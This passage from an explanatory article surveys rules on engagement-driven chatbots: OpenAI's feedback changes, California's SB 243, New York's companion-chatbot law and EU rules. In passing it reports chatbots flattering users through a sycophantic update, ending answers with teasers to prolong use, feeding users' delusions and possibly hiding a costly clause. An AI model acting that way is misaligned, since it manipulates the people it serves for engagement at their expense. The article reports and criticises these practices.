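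OpenAI also said it had changed how it uses feedback after the sycophantic update and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer at the time. Hindsight ratings have the same aim. But OpenAI's commitment is voluntary, the announcement gives no figures, and outsiders can't tell how much weight the company gives to finished tasks compared with return visits.

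California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts those that only provide customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and they must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

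An earlier version of the bill would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to encourage more use. Legislators removed that provision, so the law mostly regulates disclosure and safety. Under it, a chatbot can still end every answer with a teaser. The woman's eleven-minute conversation about her job offer would be far too short to trigger a reminder, even if she were a minor.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires companion chatbots to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. These reminders could interrupt the very long sessions in which people have become deluded, but Moore and colleagues' cases suggest that a short notice may not change the mind of someone who already believes the chatbot is conscious.

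European rules regulate the design of these systems more directly. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings and to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A platform can meet the second requirement with a chronological feed, which did not detectably reduce polarization in the Meta experiments. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban would not cover an ordinary teaser that wastes a minute, though it might conceivably cover a chatbot that concealed a costly clause.

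Neither the California law nor the New York law requires a company to disclose which user reactions it rewards in training. A regulator who found many teasers in a chatbot's replies would therefore need the company's records to learn what caused them.
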